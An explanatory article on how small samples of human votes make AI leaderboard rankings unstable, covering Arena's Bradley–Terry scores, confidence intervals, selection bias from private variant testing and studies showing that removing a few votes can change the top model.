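# Small-sample instability in human judgments used to rank and approve AI models

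## How do people's judgments rank and approve AI models, and why does sample size matter?

Human evaluation of an AI model means asking people to judge its output and turning their answers into a score, a rank or a verdict. Leaderboards and safety teams both rely on people because much of what language models produce has no answer key. A program can check a sum, but which of two condolence letters is kinder is a matter of opinion, and testing whether laboratory instructions would help a novice means giving them to novices. Collecting these judgments takes time and money, so there are often few of them.

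A small sample of human judgments can give a very different result from a large one. Pollsters and clinical researchers have dealt with this problem for a century. It is worse in AI evaluation because the leading models are rated so closely that a small error can reorder them, and because some judgments can affect whether a developer releases a model that might be dangerous.

### Four kinds of judgment

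Public votes are the most visible human judgments of AI models. On Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena and then LMArena, a visitor types a prompt (the input to a model), two anonymous models answer it, and the visitor votes for one answer, a tie, or "both are bad" before seeing the models' names. *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) reported about 240,000 votes from some 90,000 people in the site's first nine months. By 22 November 2026, the text leaderboard alone had 9,241,799 votes on 427 models (Arena, 2026). Buyers and journalists read the leaderboard to see which models lead. Developers also use it before a launch, because Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation* rules allow them to test unreleased models under anonymous labels and receive the results privately. *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (Constantin, 2026) reported that every major lab uses the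 leaderboard and that Arena's paid evaluation service had reached $100 million in annualised revenue.

Paid ratings come from annotators whom a developer or contractor hires to compare or score answers. Developers use these ratings to test one version of a model against another and also in training, where a reward model learns from annotators' comparisons to predict which answer people will prefer. A large dataset can come from a small number of people. Chiang and colleagues count 338,704 conversations from 143 people in the HH preference dataset from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models.

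Experts judge answers when a layperson cannot tell a good one from a plausible one. Chiang and colleagues used expert raters to check the public's votes. MT-bench, a test made of carefully constructed prompts, takes its preferences from expert annotators (Huang, Shen and colleagues, 2025, *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences*). In safety work, biologists, chemists or security researchers try to get dangerous help from a model on behalf of its developer or a government body such as the UK AI Security Institute.

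Developers use staff surveys and participant studies when deciding whether to release a model. Several have published capability thresholds, levels of dangerous ability at which they have promised stronger safeguards, and before a launch they must decide whether the new model has crossed one. The evidence may include a survey that asks employees whether the model could do a colleague's job, and an uplift trial, which compares how well people do a task with and without the model's help. These surveys and trials sometimes have only ten or twenty participants.

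### From votes to scores

Raw win rates would make a poor ranking, because a model that happened to meet weak opponents would look strong. Arena instead fits the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 that gives each competitor one number and derives every win probability from the differences between those numbers. On the scale that Arena displays,

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)),

where d is A's score minus B's. Equal scores mean an even chance. A lead of 7 points means that A wins 51% of the votes, 35 points means 55%, 100 points means 64%, and 400 points means 91%, or odds of ten to one. The 400 and the 10 come from chess. Chiang and colleagues write the formula with the natural exponential, and Arena stretches and shifts the fitted numbers into the range of chess's Elo ratings, which it describes as a "purely cosmetic" change. Only differences carry information. Arena therefore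 pins the scale by fixing one old model, Mixtral 8x7B Instruct, at 1,114 points, according to Huang and colleagues.

Arena's software finds the scores that make the observed votes most probable, counting a tie as half a win and half a loss. With two models, if A takes 55% of the votes, its lead is 400 × log₁₀(0.55/0.45), or 35 points. With more models, the software can also compare two models indirectly, through their results against other models. If A beats B 55% of the time and B beats C 55% of the time, the formula puts A 70 points above C and predicts that A will win 60% of votes against C, even if nobody has ever compared the two. This greatly reduces the number of votes needed, but it assumes that C isn't especially good at what A is bad at.

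Before adopting this method, Arena spent its first months using online Elo, which updates the scores after every vote and so gives recent votes more weight. That suits chess players, who improve with practice. LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena* (2023), an announcement by the research group that founded the site, explains that Arena switched because the online ratings had varied considerably and because most models stay fixed after release, so the order of the votes should not matter.

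### How far off a score can be

Suppose model A wins 55 of 100 votes against model B. Another 100 votes would probably split differently. The standard error is the typical distance between an estimate and the value that unlimited data of the same kind would give. For a share p of n independent votes, it is √(p(1 − p)/n), which here is √(0.55 × 0.45/100), or about 5 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate. Intervals calculated this way contain the true value in 95% of repeated samples.

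For A the interval runs from about 45% to 65%. On the score scale the two ends convert to a deficit of 33 points and a lead of 106, so A's lead is 35 points, give or take about 69. B may well be the better model. More votes narrow the range, though slowly:

| Votes | 95% interval for A's share | A's lead, in points |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 45% to 65% | 35 ± 69 |
| 400 | 50% to 60% | 35 ± 34 |
| 1,000 | 52% to 58% | 35 ± 22 |
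| 10,000 | 54% to 56% | 35 ± 7 |

The error shrinks with the square root of the number of votes, so halving it takes four times as many votes, and cutting it to a tenth takes a hundred times as many. For close contests, the 95% margin in points is roughly 680 divided by the square root of the number of votes. This approximation is close to Arena's published margins, even though Arena's calculation covers hundreds of opponents. In mid-November 2026, Arena gave ±10 for a model with 4,273 votes (the approximation gives 10.4), ±5 for one with 20,779 (4.7) and ±21 for one with 819 (24).

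Claude Fable 5.1's margin narrowed in the same way as it gathered votes. It joined the text board in early September with a score of 1,504 ±11 from 2,906 votes, according to IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a Chinese technology site's weekly digest of the rankings. By mid-November it had seven times as many votes and a margin of ±5. A new model's margin depends mostly on the votes it took part in, so the nine million votes on the whole board do little to narrow it.

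The margin of error is larger in the smaller studies behind release decisions. A percentage from sixteen people can have a margin of error of about 24 percentage points either way, so the result may be consistent with both a harmless model and a dangerous one.

The formula also understates the uncertainty somewhat, because it treats votes as independent. Raters have different tastes and prompts bring out different behavior in a model, so 1,000 votes from ten people give a less precise estimate than 1,000 votes from a thousand people. The difference depends on the variance components, which are the shares of the total variation that come from raters, prompts and other sources.

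### Why ranks move more than scores

A 5-point error in a model's score can move it past all the models whose scores are within those 5 points, and near the top of a leaderboard there can be many.

Suppose model A truly wins 51% of votes against model B, a lead of 7 rating points. The probability that the observed order is wrong is about 42% after 100 votes, which is little better than a coin toss. It falls to 26% after 1,000 votes and 2% after 10,000. A falls behind whenever sampling error lowers its observed share by more than one percentage point, and at 100 votes the standard error is five percentage points.

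On 22 November 2026, two Google models led Arena's text board, with Gemini 4 Carbon at 1,527 points and Gemini 4 Argon 7 points behind at 1,520. Six days earlier the gap had been 4 points, and the 16 November edition of IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026) sensibly treated the two as joint first. Carbon's score was then based on 4,273 votes. If the errors in the two scores were independent, the margin of error on the 4-point gap was about 11 points, nearly three times the gap.

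Scores are even closer together further down the ranking. On the 22 November board, the models in fifth to tenth place were within 6 points of each other, and another 5 points would have moved Claude Opus 4.7 (High) from tenth to sixth. Scores were more spread out in the site's early days. The sixteen models that LMSYS listed in December 2023 spanned 201 points, while the top fifteen in November 2026 spanned 34. Better models have therefore made the ranking harder to establish, and a vote count that was once more than enough to separate the leaders may no longer be sufficient.

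Arena shows how uncertain each rank is by printing a rank spread beside it, which gives the best and worst ranks that the confidence intervals allow. In mid-November, Kimi K3.1 Pro, a model from the Chinese developer Moonshot, ranked 24th on 3,995 votes, with a spread from 9th to 50th.

### Errors that more votes leave in place

Sampling error is the part of an estimate's error that comes from having a limited number of judgments, and it shrinks as that number grows. Bias is systematic error in how the judgments are produced, and collecting more judgments of the same kind does not reduce it.

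Suppose A wins 55% of votes among Arena's visitors but would win only 52% among a company's intended customers. After 100 votes, the confidence interval runs from 45% to 65%, which includes 52%. After 10,000 votes, it runs from 54% to 56%, which excludes the correct figure for those customers. More votes reduce the standard error but not the bias, which here is 3 percentage points. The average squared error is the square of the bias plus the square of the standard error, so the typical error falls from 5.8 points at 100 votes to 3.0 at 10,000, and further votes barely reduce it.

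A skew like this is likely on any public site, since visitors decide for themselves whether to take part and what to ask. Chiang and colleagues report that 77% of the conversations in Arena's early data were in English and 5% in Chinese. A firm that sells to Indonesian schools would learn something from these users' judgments, but it would be hard to say how much.

A rating gap that seems too large to be chance may still reflect bias, a problem LMSYS faced in 2023. The March and June 2023 versions of OpenAI's GPT-4 scored 1,201 and 1,152. The June version had nearly 12,000 votes, and LMSYS considered the 49-point gap significant. But the March version had left the site in June, so different voters had judged the two versions against different opponents. LMSYS said either difference might explain the gap, or people might have liked the older version better. More votes for the June version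 alone could not have separated these explanations. LMSYS put the March version back online and collected 1,000 new votes on it, including direct comparisons with the June version. The March version still did well, which is some evidence that the earlier voters had not simply been more generous, but does not settle the matter.

Developers can also bias the rankings. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) counted 27 private variants that Meta tested on Arena before releasing Llama 4, and used simulations and live tests to show that providers get inflated scores when they can choose to publish only their best. They also raised the share of Arena data in a model's training mix from zero to 70%, and its win rate on ArenaHard, a test drawn from Arena prompts, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. A model can therefore rise in the rankings partly by fitting Arena's prompts. Collecting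 more votes would measure that rise accurately but would not show how much of it carries over to other uses.

Singh and colleagues also warned that there was no guarantee that the version on the leaderboard was the one customers could use. If the two differ, even a million votes only give a precise score for a different model from the one customers use. Arena's current rules require a provider that wants an early listing to confirm in writing that the pre-release model is identical to the one it will launch. Providers may still test several variants in private first, but Arena marks the score of a model tested this way as preliminary until enough new votes have come in after the release.

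## What goes wrong when a model is ranked on its first votes?

A model's first published score is usually its least precise, but it is the one that appears in launch announcements and news stories. Chance or an unusual mix of early voters and prompts can push it up or down. A developer can also raise it by trying many versions and entering the one with the luckiest score.

### When Arena publishes a score

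Under *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, Arena's policy as of 30 April 2026, Arena adds a publicly available model to its anonymous battles and lists it once its rating "stabilizes", which takes at least 1,000 votes and typically more. The policy does not define "stabilizes". Once testing of such a model has begun, nobody can pause it or withhold the result.

After 1,000 votes, the 95% interval for a model's score is still wider than the 34 points that separated the first and fifteenth text models in November 2026. New models on the main text board tend to have about 3,000 votes, which reduces the margin to 10 or 12 points, but they can have far fewer on boards for particular kinds of prompt. On 3 August 2026, IT之家 reported that Kimi K3 Max was in eighth place for coding with 947 votes. Its margin of 20 points covered every score from third place to 29th.

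Models that a developer tested privately before release carry a "preliminary" tag until enough fresh votes have come in. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* dates this tag to 18 September 2025. Until then, Arena had announced such models after 2,000 votes, counted from the start of testing, according to *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, published under the site's former name, LMArena. That response proposed a "provisional" mark that would last for 2,000 fresh votes and apply only where a developer had tested more than ten models in parallel. The tag Arena adopted is broader, covering every model tested before release, but the policy doesn't specify how many fresh votes are enough.

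Whether readers notice the "preliminary" tag depends on who reports the rank. When OpenAI launched ChatGPT Images 2.5 on 8 September 2026, its two new models, Sunburst and Flare, took first and second place for image generation. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI raises its own bar with ChatGPT Images 2.5* reported that both entries were preliminary, with 3,149 and 2,856 votes against 78,731 for their predecessor, and that their order was unsettled. Developers disclose less. Microsoft AI's *MAI-Image-2.6 launches at No. 2 on Arena* (2026) gives a rank and a gain of 79 points over the previous model, but no vote count or margin of error. Three days before that announcement, SpaceXAI had claimed second place on the same board for its own image model, according to DataNorth's *SpaceXAI releases Grok Imagine Image 2.0*. By 9 September, Microsoft's model was fourth.

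### Three newcomers in the summer of 2026

IT之家's weekly tables show a few models as their votes accumulated. The table below uses figures from the editions of 3 August, 10 August and 7 September.

| Model and board | 3 August | 10 August | 7 September |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8 Max, text | 1,496 ±10, 5th, 3,327 votes | 1,497, 6th | 1,480 ±6, 22nd, 13,346 votes |
| Kimi K3 Max, text | 1,485 ±10, 13th, 3,556 votes | 1,485, 14th | 1,489 ±5, 12th, 18,090 votes |
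| Claude Opus 5 Max, front-end coding | 1,705 ±15, 1st, 2,192 votes | 1,686, 1st | 1,688 ±8, 3rd, 10,904 votes |

Qwen3.8 Max, from the Chinese company Alibaba, fell most sharply. It debuted in the top five, which IT之家 reported in a headline, but was 22nd five weeks later. Newcomers explain little of this, because its debut score of 1,496 would still have placed it seventh in September. It fell the other fifteen places because its score dropped by 16 points.

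The September score includes the votes behind the August one, so chance would typically change the score by less than either margin might suggest. The typical change is the square root of the difference between the squared standard errors (√(5.1² − 3.1²)), or about 4 points, and Qwen fell by 16. Arena rounds its margins and treats votes as independent, so the true figure may be more like 5 or 6 points, and Qwen stands out here because it moved more than other models did. Even so, chance alone is an unlikely explanation. The older Claude models near the top moved by 2 points at most over the same weeks, so the whole scale had not shifted. Something about Qwen's voters, their prompts or the model itself had probably changed, but the published scores don't show which.

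Kimi K3 Max's score, by contrast, stayed close to the one its first votes had given it. It rose by 4 points in September and stood at 1,488 in late November, when IT之家 ranked the model 22nd. The model had dropped nine places since August despite gaining 3 points, because better models had arrived. Qwen also fell in the autumn, from 22nd to 26th, while its score rose from 1,480 to 1,484. A falling rank is therefore poor evidence that a model's first score was wrong, and one has to check whether the score itself changed.

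### Chance, a different public or a different model

Extra votes shrink the error due to chance, but not the effect of a different public or a different model.

Arena's voters and their prompts change over time. LMArena's *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data* compared votes from April to July 2025 with older ones and found more coding prompts and more hard prompts. Slightly more than half of the newer prompts were in English, compared with the 77% that Chiang and colleagues reported for the site's early data. LMArena attributed most of an apparent drop in instruction-following prompts to a stricter labelling program. It also studied follow-up votes, which visitors cast when they continue a conversation after the first vote, and which made up about 30% of the total. Counting these votes lowered the score of every Gemini model and raised the scores of Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Llama 4 Maverick.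 The models were the same in both calculations, so the difference came entirely from the mix of votes.

When models' scores are close, even a modest shift in the mix of prompts can matter. For example, if a model leads its rival by 30 points on coding and is level with it on everything else, its overall lead grows from about 8 points to 12 when coding rises from 26% of prompts to 40%. The effect is worse for a model that Arena has retired, because its score still depends on the prompts from when it was active, a problem that Singh and colleagues raised at NeurIPS.

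Early voters can also be unrepresentative of the current public. Arena (2026) announced on 21 April that OpenAI's GPT-Image-2 ranked first for image generation with 1,512 points, 242 more than the next model. Two weeks later, Arena updated the model's scores and said the new figure "reflects performance across Arena's full user base". This wording suggests that the old one came from only some of Arena's users.

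The best-known case of a ranked model differing from the released one is Meta's Llama 4, in April 2025. The entry on Arena was labelled "Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental". In a statement reproduced by Willison (2025), Arena said that this version was customised to appeal to human voters and that Meta should have made this clearer. Arena publicly released more than 2,000 of the model's battles and added a separate entry for the version that Meta had published on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models. The votes may have measured the experimental version accurately, but people read its score as the score of the model they could download. The episode therefore does not prove that Arena's scores are unreliable, although commentators sometimes cite it as proof. Under Arena's current policy, a model whose public release differs from the tested version is removed from the leaderboard until Arena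 has tested it again.

Other changes of this kind are harder to notice. A model can behave differently on another company's servers, and in August 2026 Arena rescored two of the Cosmos3 image models using their native service instead of an outside host. When a developer announces an update, the new version normally gets its own entry. Alibaba's September revision of Qwen3.8 Max, for example, was listed separately from the original on the front-end coding board and scored 16 points higher. If an update were not announced, votes on the new version would be counted toward the old version's score.

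### When Arena changes the count

Some movement in the scores comes from changes to Arena's methods. These changes are usually improvements, but they mean scores from different months may not be comparable.

In July 2025 Arena began weighting each battle in inverse proportion to how often its pairing appears. Some pairings have many more votes than others because new models have had fewer battles than old ones, and the site shows new and leading models more often. The weighting can reduce precision. If a model has 900 votes against one opponent and 100 against another, giving the two opponents equal weight makes each vote in the smaller group count nine times as much as one in the larger group. The variance of the average is then proportional to ¼ × (1/900 + 1/100) = 1/360, so the 1,000 votes are only as precise as 360 evenly spread ones. The margin of error grows from 22 points to 36.

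Arena reported wider intervals and more ties as a result, particularly on boards with few votes per model. This is a reasonable tradeoff, since the old intervals were narrower partly because most of the weight went to whichever pairings happened to come up most often. Arena had also switched from calculating the intervals by repeatedly resampling the votes to using a direct formula, but the two methods gave nearly the same results.

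On 12 May 2026 Arena began counting votes from direct chats, in which a visitor talks to a single model. Since March it had been turning 10% of these chats into battles between two randomly chosen models. The extra votes narrow the confidence intervals sooner, but they come with longer and harder prompts and more coding, so they also change the mix of prompts. Arena found that visitors favoured the answer on the left in these battles, and that a model had an advantage if its developer had also made the model that wrote the earlier part of the chat.

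To correct for this, Arena added two terms to the Bradley–Terry formula on its text, vision, search and document boards. In a converted chat, the score difference d becomes d + b + c, where b is the advantage of being on the left and c is the advantage of a shared developer, if either model has one. The software estimates b, c and the models' scores together from the votes. This removes the average bias but probably not all bias, because the advantage of a shared developer seems to vary by developer. In the 2025 data, LMArena found that Gemini models did better in later rounds when the earlier answers came from other Gemini models, while the results for OpenAI's models were mixed. A single value of c would therefore correct too little for some developers and too much for others.

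Arena also revises scores by removing votes. On 13 January 2026 it finished an overhaul that applied its filters more consistently, including the one for prompts that ask a model to reveal its identity. Arena reported minimal changes in rank but warned that models with fewer votes might see larger swings. Removing a random tenth of 1,000 votes typically moves a score by nearly 4 points, while removing a tenth of 50,000 moves it by half a point. Removing votes picked for their influence can move it far more. A tenth is a realistic share because Arena's filter against repeated prompts, which it strengthened in July 2025, discards about 10% of all votes.

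In the most drastic revision, on 12 July 2026, Arena recalculated the scores of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on the code, vision, document and search boards using only votes cast on or after 1 July. This discarded all the votes from June, when the model was listed. Arena gave no reason in the changelog entry. Discarding the early votes would make sense if the model or its settings had changed, or if the early data were faulty, and a reader comparing the June and July scores would want to know which.

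### Why a steady score can still be wrong

Waiting for a rating to stabilize doesn't ensure that it is accurate. A running score becomes steadier as votes accumulate whether or not it is right, because each new vote is a smaller part of the total. Between the 1,000th and 1,100th votes, a score typically moves by about 3 points, but its standard error is still about 11, so a score that looks settled on a graph could easily be off by 15 points.

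If the votes are independent and the public isn't changing, a flat line is no evidence of accuracy. Suppose 1,000 votes have split 550 to 450. The best estimate of the model's win rate is 55%, with a margin of error of 3 percentage points. These figures depend only on the vote totals, so it makes no difference whether the running share stayed at 55% throughout or wandered between 50% and 60%. A flat line does suggest that the voters, the prompts and the model didn't change much during the test.

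Stopping does more damage when the decision depends on the current score than when it depends only on whether the score has levelled off, which mainly creates false confidence. Suppose two models are equally good, and someone checks the votes periodically and declares a winner once the 95% interval for the gap excludes zero. A single check at a planned number of votes produces a false winner 5% of the time. With five evenly spaced checks this rises to 14%, with ten to 19%, and anyone who keeps checking forever will eventually get one. Early winners' leads are also exaggerated. After 200 votes, a model has to appear 48 points ahead to pass the test, so if one of these equal models passes at that stage, its measured lead is at least 48 points when its true lead is zero.

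This can happen without anyone cheating. Staff might give a surprising score another week to settle but publish an expected one at once. Arena's ban on pausing public tests stops developers from choosing when a score is published, but Arena still chooses, by an undisclosed criterion. It could fix the number of votes in advance, or use confidence intervals designed to stay valid however often someone checks the results.

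### The best of 27 tries

A developer that can test in private can benefit from chance more simply, by entering many versions and keeping the one with the highest score. Suppose it enters 27 equally good versions and each gets about 1,000 votes, which gives each score a standard error of 11 points. The largest of 27 random errors is, on average, 2.0 standard errors above zero, so the winning version will look about 22 points better than it is, a selection bias known as the winner's curse.

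For other numbers of versions, the multiplier is 0.56 for two, 1.54 for ten and 2.25 for fifty. It grows very slowly, roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of versions. The number of votes matters more, because the bias is proportional to the standard error:

| Equally good versions tested | 1,000 votes each | 3,000 votes each | 10,000 votes each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 points too high | 4 | 2 |
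| 10 | 17 | 10 | 5 |
| 27 | 22 | 13 | 7 |
| 50 | 25 | 14 | 8 |

The 95% interval reported with the winner's score doesn't account for the winner having been picked as the best of 27 versions. Each version has a 2.5% chance of scoring so high by luck that its whole interval lies above its true score. The chance that this happens to none of the 27 is 0.975²⁷, or about 50%, so the winner's interval contains its true score only about half the time, instead of 95% of the time.

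Some of this bias would exist even if every developer entered only one model. Dozens of models join the boards each season, and those that make headlines by debuting at the top are more likely than the rest to have had favourable early votes. Claude Opus 5 Max led the front-end board at 1,705 points and had dropped to 1,686 a week later. A drop is expected when a model's early votes were unusually favourable, but a single case can't show that luck was the reason.

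### The dispute over private testing

*The Leaderboard Illusion*, by Singh and colleagues, brought this bias to public attention. From battles they collected between January and March 2025, the researchers identified ten private models from Google and the 27 from Meta, plus 16 more from Meta on the vision board, but none from academic labs. Many of the researchers work for Cohere, whose models compete on Arena, and they used Cohere's access to run an experiment. In March 2025 they entered two copies of Cohere's Aya-Vision-8B without telling Arena that they were identical. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four models in between. They also entered two different versions of the larger Aya-Vision-32B, both serious candidates for release, which scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models in between.

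LMArena replied that the identical copies had overlapping confidence intervals and that the difference was ordinary noise. That is correct, since with margins of about 21 points on each score, two identical models would end up at least 17 points apart about one time in four. But this hardly answers the criticism, because a developer who publishes the higher of two scores is exploiting that noise. The 38-point gap between the larger models is harder to attribute to chance, because it would occur only about 3% of the time if the two were equally good. One version probably did appeal more to Arena's voters.

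Singh and colleagues and LMArena disagreed most about how much a developer could gain by testing many variants. Singh and colleagues simulated a family of variants with an average score of 1,200 and recorded the best score. Their paper's summary gives a gain of about 100 points for 10 variants, but the body gives about 50 points for 20. They can't both be right, since more variants should give a larger gain. LMArena objected that the original plot showed draws from a bell curve whose width Singh and colleagues had chosen arbitrarily. Using real Arena data, LMArena estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes.

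A technical note from Arena, *Feedback on Figure 7*, identifies the main reason for the gap. Variants can score differently because some really are better, or because of sampling error, and the simulation combined the two. Let t be the spread (standard deviation) of the variants' true scores, s the standard error, and m the multiplier from the previous section. The best observed score will then exceed the family's average by about

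m × √(t² + s²),

and the share of this that is pure luck is s² / (t² + s²). If 27 variants have a true spread of 20 points and a standard error of 11, the best one will score about 46 points above the average. About 35 of those points are real and 11 are luck.

Arena is right that the larger figures don't measure false gains. Its own estimate of 11 points is also believable, as the table above gives 14 for the same case with fully independent errors. Its conclusion that the boost is "minimal" is less convincing, because another 11 points would have lifted the tenth model to fourth in IT之家's figures for the week to 22 November 2026.

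Arena's other main argument was that the bias fades as fresh votes come in. This is true if enough of them arrive, because luck in choosing a version has no effect on votes cast afterwards. If a model's first 3,000 votes make it look 13 points too good, and they stay in the count, then 9,000 fresh votes cut the error to about 3 points. But a model may get few fresh votes on some boards. Kimi K3 Max gained more than 14,000 votes on the text board between early August and early September, while its total on the front-end coding board rose only from 4,366 to 4,546, according to IT之家. Either few people had voted on it there in that time or Arena had dropped some of the early votes. Even when the bias fades quickly, it is still present when the model's launch is announced.

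The real part of the gain doesn't fade, and the dispute over it is about what the leaderboard is for. According to The Decoder, Arena's team argued that it is good for developers to tune models to the preferences of millions of people, and that a benchmark should help them find their best model. That is reasonable if the aim is to please Arena's visitors. Singh and colleagues cared more about fairness between developers. In another of their simulations, a weaker family of models overtook a stronger one because its developer could choose among many variants, while the stronger family's developer entered only one. LMArena answered that any developer could test as many variants as its capacity allowed, and that it had helped Cohere test nine models before release in 2025, two to three times as many as xAI or OpenAI. This policy still favours a company with enough staff and computing power to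 produce 27 candidates.

Singh and colleagues asked Arena to publish every private score permanently and to limit each developer to a few variants at a time, suggesting three. Arena's April 2026 policy does neither. Arena is open about private testing, which removes the complaint about secrecy, and it uses a preliminary tag to warn readers that a score may be partly luck. But it doesn't require developers to reveal how many versions they tried, so a reader who sees the tag can't tell whether the score was the only one or the best of 27.

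## How can two votes change which model is first?

Removing two votes can change which model is first if the top two scores are almost equal and those votes were keeping the leader ahead. Huang and colleagues at MIT and IBM found such a pair among 57,477 votes from Chatbot Arena. Without those two votes, two versions of GPT-4 swapped first and second place.

This result shows how close the top two models were, but it is weaker evidence that the votes were of poor quality. It attracted attention because it seems to show that even a large number of votes does little to keep a ranking stable.

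### Finding the votes that matter

The obvious approach is to remove every possible small group of votes and recalculate the ranking each time. This is impossible in practice, because there are more than 10¹⁹⁴ ways to choose 57 votes from 57,000, according to MIT News' *Study* (2026), the university's account of the work. Huang and colleagues instead adapted a shortcut from Broderick, Giordano and Meager (2020), in *An Automatic Finite-Sample Robustness Metric*, who had developed it to test economics papers. It has five steps:

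1. Fit the Bradley–Terry scores to all the votes.
2. Draw a line under the top model, or the top three, five, ten or twenty, and pair each model above the line with each one below it. Start with the pair whose scores are closest.
3. Estimate how much the gap between the two scores would change without each vote.
4. Remove the votes that do most to keep the gap open, up to a chosen share of the total.
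5. Fit the scores again to the remaining votes and see whether the two models have swapped. If they haven't, try the next pair.

The third step saves the time. It uses a first-order approximation, which treats the effect of removing a vote as a straight line and adds up the effects of several votes. If the opponents' scores stay fixed, removing one vote changes a model's score by about

174 × (p − y) / I points,

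where y is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, p is the predicted chance of a win, and I is the sum of p(1 − p) over all the model's votes. In close contests, I is about a quarter of the number of votes. For a model with 1,800 votes, roughly the average in this dataset, removing a loss in an even contest adds 0.2 points. Removing a loss in a contest that the model had a 90% chance of winning adds 0.35. The most influential votes are therefore often upsets.

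Huang and colleagues confirm each swap they report by recalculating the scores in full, so anyone with the data can delete the same votes and get the same result. Failing to find a swap does not prove that none exists. Several votes can have a large effect together although none stands out alone, which statisticians call masking, and the shortcut can miss such groups. The smallest number of deletions that would cause a swap may therefore be lower than the number reported.

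### How few votes it took

*A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation* (Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi, 2026) reports a similar search on most of the same datasets. It also reports how many results would have to be reversed, rather than removed, to change the leader. The table gives the figures from both searches. An "AI judge" is a language model that votes in place of people.

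| Dataset | Votes or games | Removals, 2025 search | Removals, 2026 search | Reversals, 2026 search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | 57,477 | 2 (0.003%) | 5 | 3 |
| NBA basketball | 109,892 | 17 (0.02%) | 24 | 15 |
| Chatbot Arena, AI judge | 49,938 | 9 (0.02%) | 9 | 6 |
| Vision Arena (images) | 29,845 | 28 (0.09%) | 50 | 25 |
| Webdev Arena (web design) | 10,501 | 18 (0.17%) | 179 | 12 |
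| Search Arena (web search) | 24,469 | 61 (0.25%) | not tested | not tested |
| MT-bench, AI judge | 2,400 | 40 (1.67%) | not tested | not tested |
| ATP men's tennis | 278 | 6 (2.16%) | 6 | 3 |
| MT-bench, experts | 3,355 | 92 (2.74%) | 92 | 46 |

The searches differ most on Webdev Arena, where the earlier one changed the top model by removing 18 votes and the later one by removing 179. Either the later search missed a much smaller group of votes or the two teams fitted the scores slightly differently.

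Removing a single vote from Chatbot Arena changed which models were in the top ten, and removing a different one changed the top twenty. Changing the top five took three removals, and changing the top three took 29. The number of removals depends on how close the two models on either side of the cutoff are, so it doesn't rise or fall steadily with the size of the group.

The 2026 search reused historical data in which models such as GPT-4 and Claude-v1 ranked at the top. The arithmetic still applies to newer leaderboards. In mid-November 2026, Gemini 4 Carbon led by 4 points and had 4,273 votes. Removing one of its wins from a close contest would have lowered its score by about 0.08 points, so around 50 well-chosen removals would have erased the lead.

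Fifty votes are less than 0.001% of the nine million on that board, but more than 1% of the votes involving Carbon. The second percentage is more informative, because percentages of the whole board make a ranking look more fragile than it is, especially when the board has many models. In Huang and colleagues' Chatbot Arena tests, every vote they removed involved at least one of the two models that swapped, so most of the 57,477 votes had little effect on the result.

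### Were the two votes mistakes?

The same version of GPT-4 lost both votes to much weaker models, Vicuna-13b and the 45th-ranked StripedHyena-Nous-7B. One voter had asked how to make Python code that others could install, and preferred Vicuna's answer even though it broke off before the end. The other, a student, wanted ideas for C++ projects to put on a CV. StripedHyena suggested projects such as chatbots and recommendation systems, many of which have no particular connection to C++. Huang and colleagues showed both pairs of answers to a newer model, GPT-5.1, which rated GPT-4's as clearly better. Broderick told MIT News that the voters might have clicked the wrong button, not paid attention, or not known which answer was better.

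Deleting the votes the search finds would bias the ranking, because the search removes upsets that hurt one model and leaves in place any lucky wins that helped it. Under the Bradley–Terry model, some upsets are expected, and a model with a 95% chance of winning should still lose one vote in twenty. Arena could use the search to decide which votes to inspect, but it would need a rule for deleting them that doesn't depend on which model benefits.

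### A fragile ranking or a near-tie?

By contrast, the leader usually stayed first when Huang and colleagues removed votes at random. They ran 100 trials on each dataset, removing 1% of the votes each time. On Chatbot Arena, the leader stayed first in 77 of the 100 trials, and in 97% of trials when they removed only 0.1%. On all the other datasets, the leader stayed first every time.

The Chatbot Arena figure also shows how small the lead was. Removing a random 1% of votes typically changes a gap by a tenth of its standard error. For this to change the leader in 23% of trials, the gap must have been only about 0.07 standard errors. The two GPT-4 versions were practically tied, which anyone could have seen from the margins of error without removing any votes.

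The lead was harder to overturn when the leader had no near-equal rival. When Huang and colleagues excluded every vote involving the second-placed model, they had to remove 38 of the remaining votes to change the leader. When they excluded the models in second to fifth place, they had to remove 63. The basketball result also suggests that close competition matters more than careless voting. Game results don't depend on voters, yet removing 17 of 109,892 games changed the top team.

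More votes don't necessarily make a lead pass this test. In a contest between two models, removing as many of the leader's wins as its margin of victory produces a tie. If A beats B by 55 votes to 45, that takes 10 removals, or 10% of the votes. The lead looks robust to removal, but 100 votes are too few to show that A is better. If A instead wins 50.05% of 10 million votes, its lead of 10,000 votes is more than three standard errors, so chance is an unlikely explanation, but removing 0.1% of the votes produces a tie.

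Broderick and colleagues explain that how sensitive a result is to removing a few observations depends on the size of the effect relative to the variation between individual observations. Unlike the standard error, this ratio doesn't shrink as the sample grows, so a result can remain sensitive even in a huge dataset that fits the model perfectly. In a study of small loans to 16,500 Mexican households, removing one household changed the estimated effect on business profit from a loss of $4.55 per fortnight to a gain of $0.40. The original estimate had a standard error of $5.88, so its sign was already uncertain. A single vote records only a win, a loss or a tie, so it can't distort a ranking as much as one very large profit can distort an average.

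Azar, Feldman and Nadler (2025) later reached a more reassuring theoretical result for ordinary least squares, the standard method for fitting a straight line to data. In *Robustness of OLS to sample removals*, they proved that if the observations are independent, removing any small share of them is very unlikely to change the estimate much. They traced earlier cases of extreme sensitivity to very large values or to correlated observations. This is compatible with Broderick and colleagues' argument, since even a tiny change can reverse the sign of an estimate that is close to zero. The proof doesn't cover Bradley–Terry scores, but correlation is relevant to Arena because one person can cast many votes.

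### What the check adds to a confidence interval

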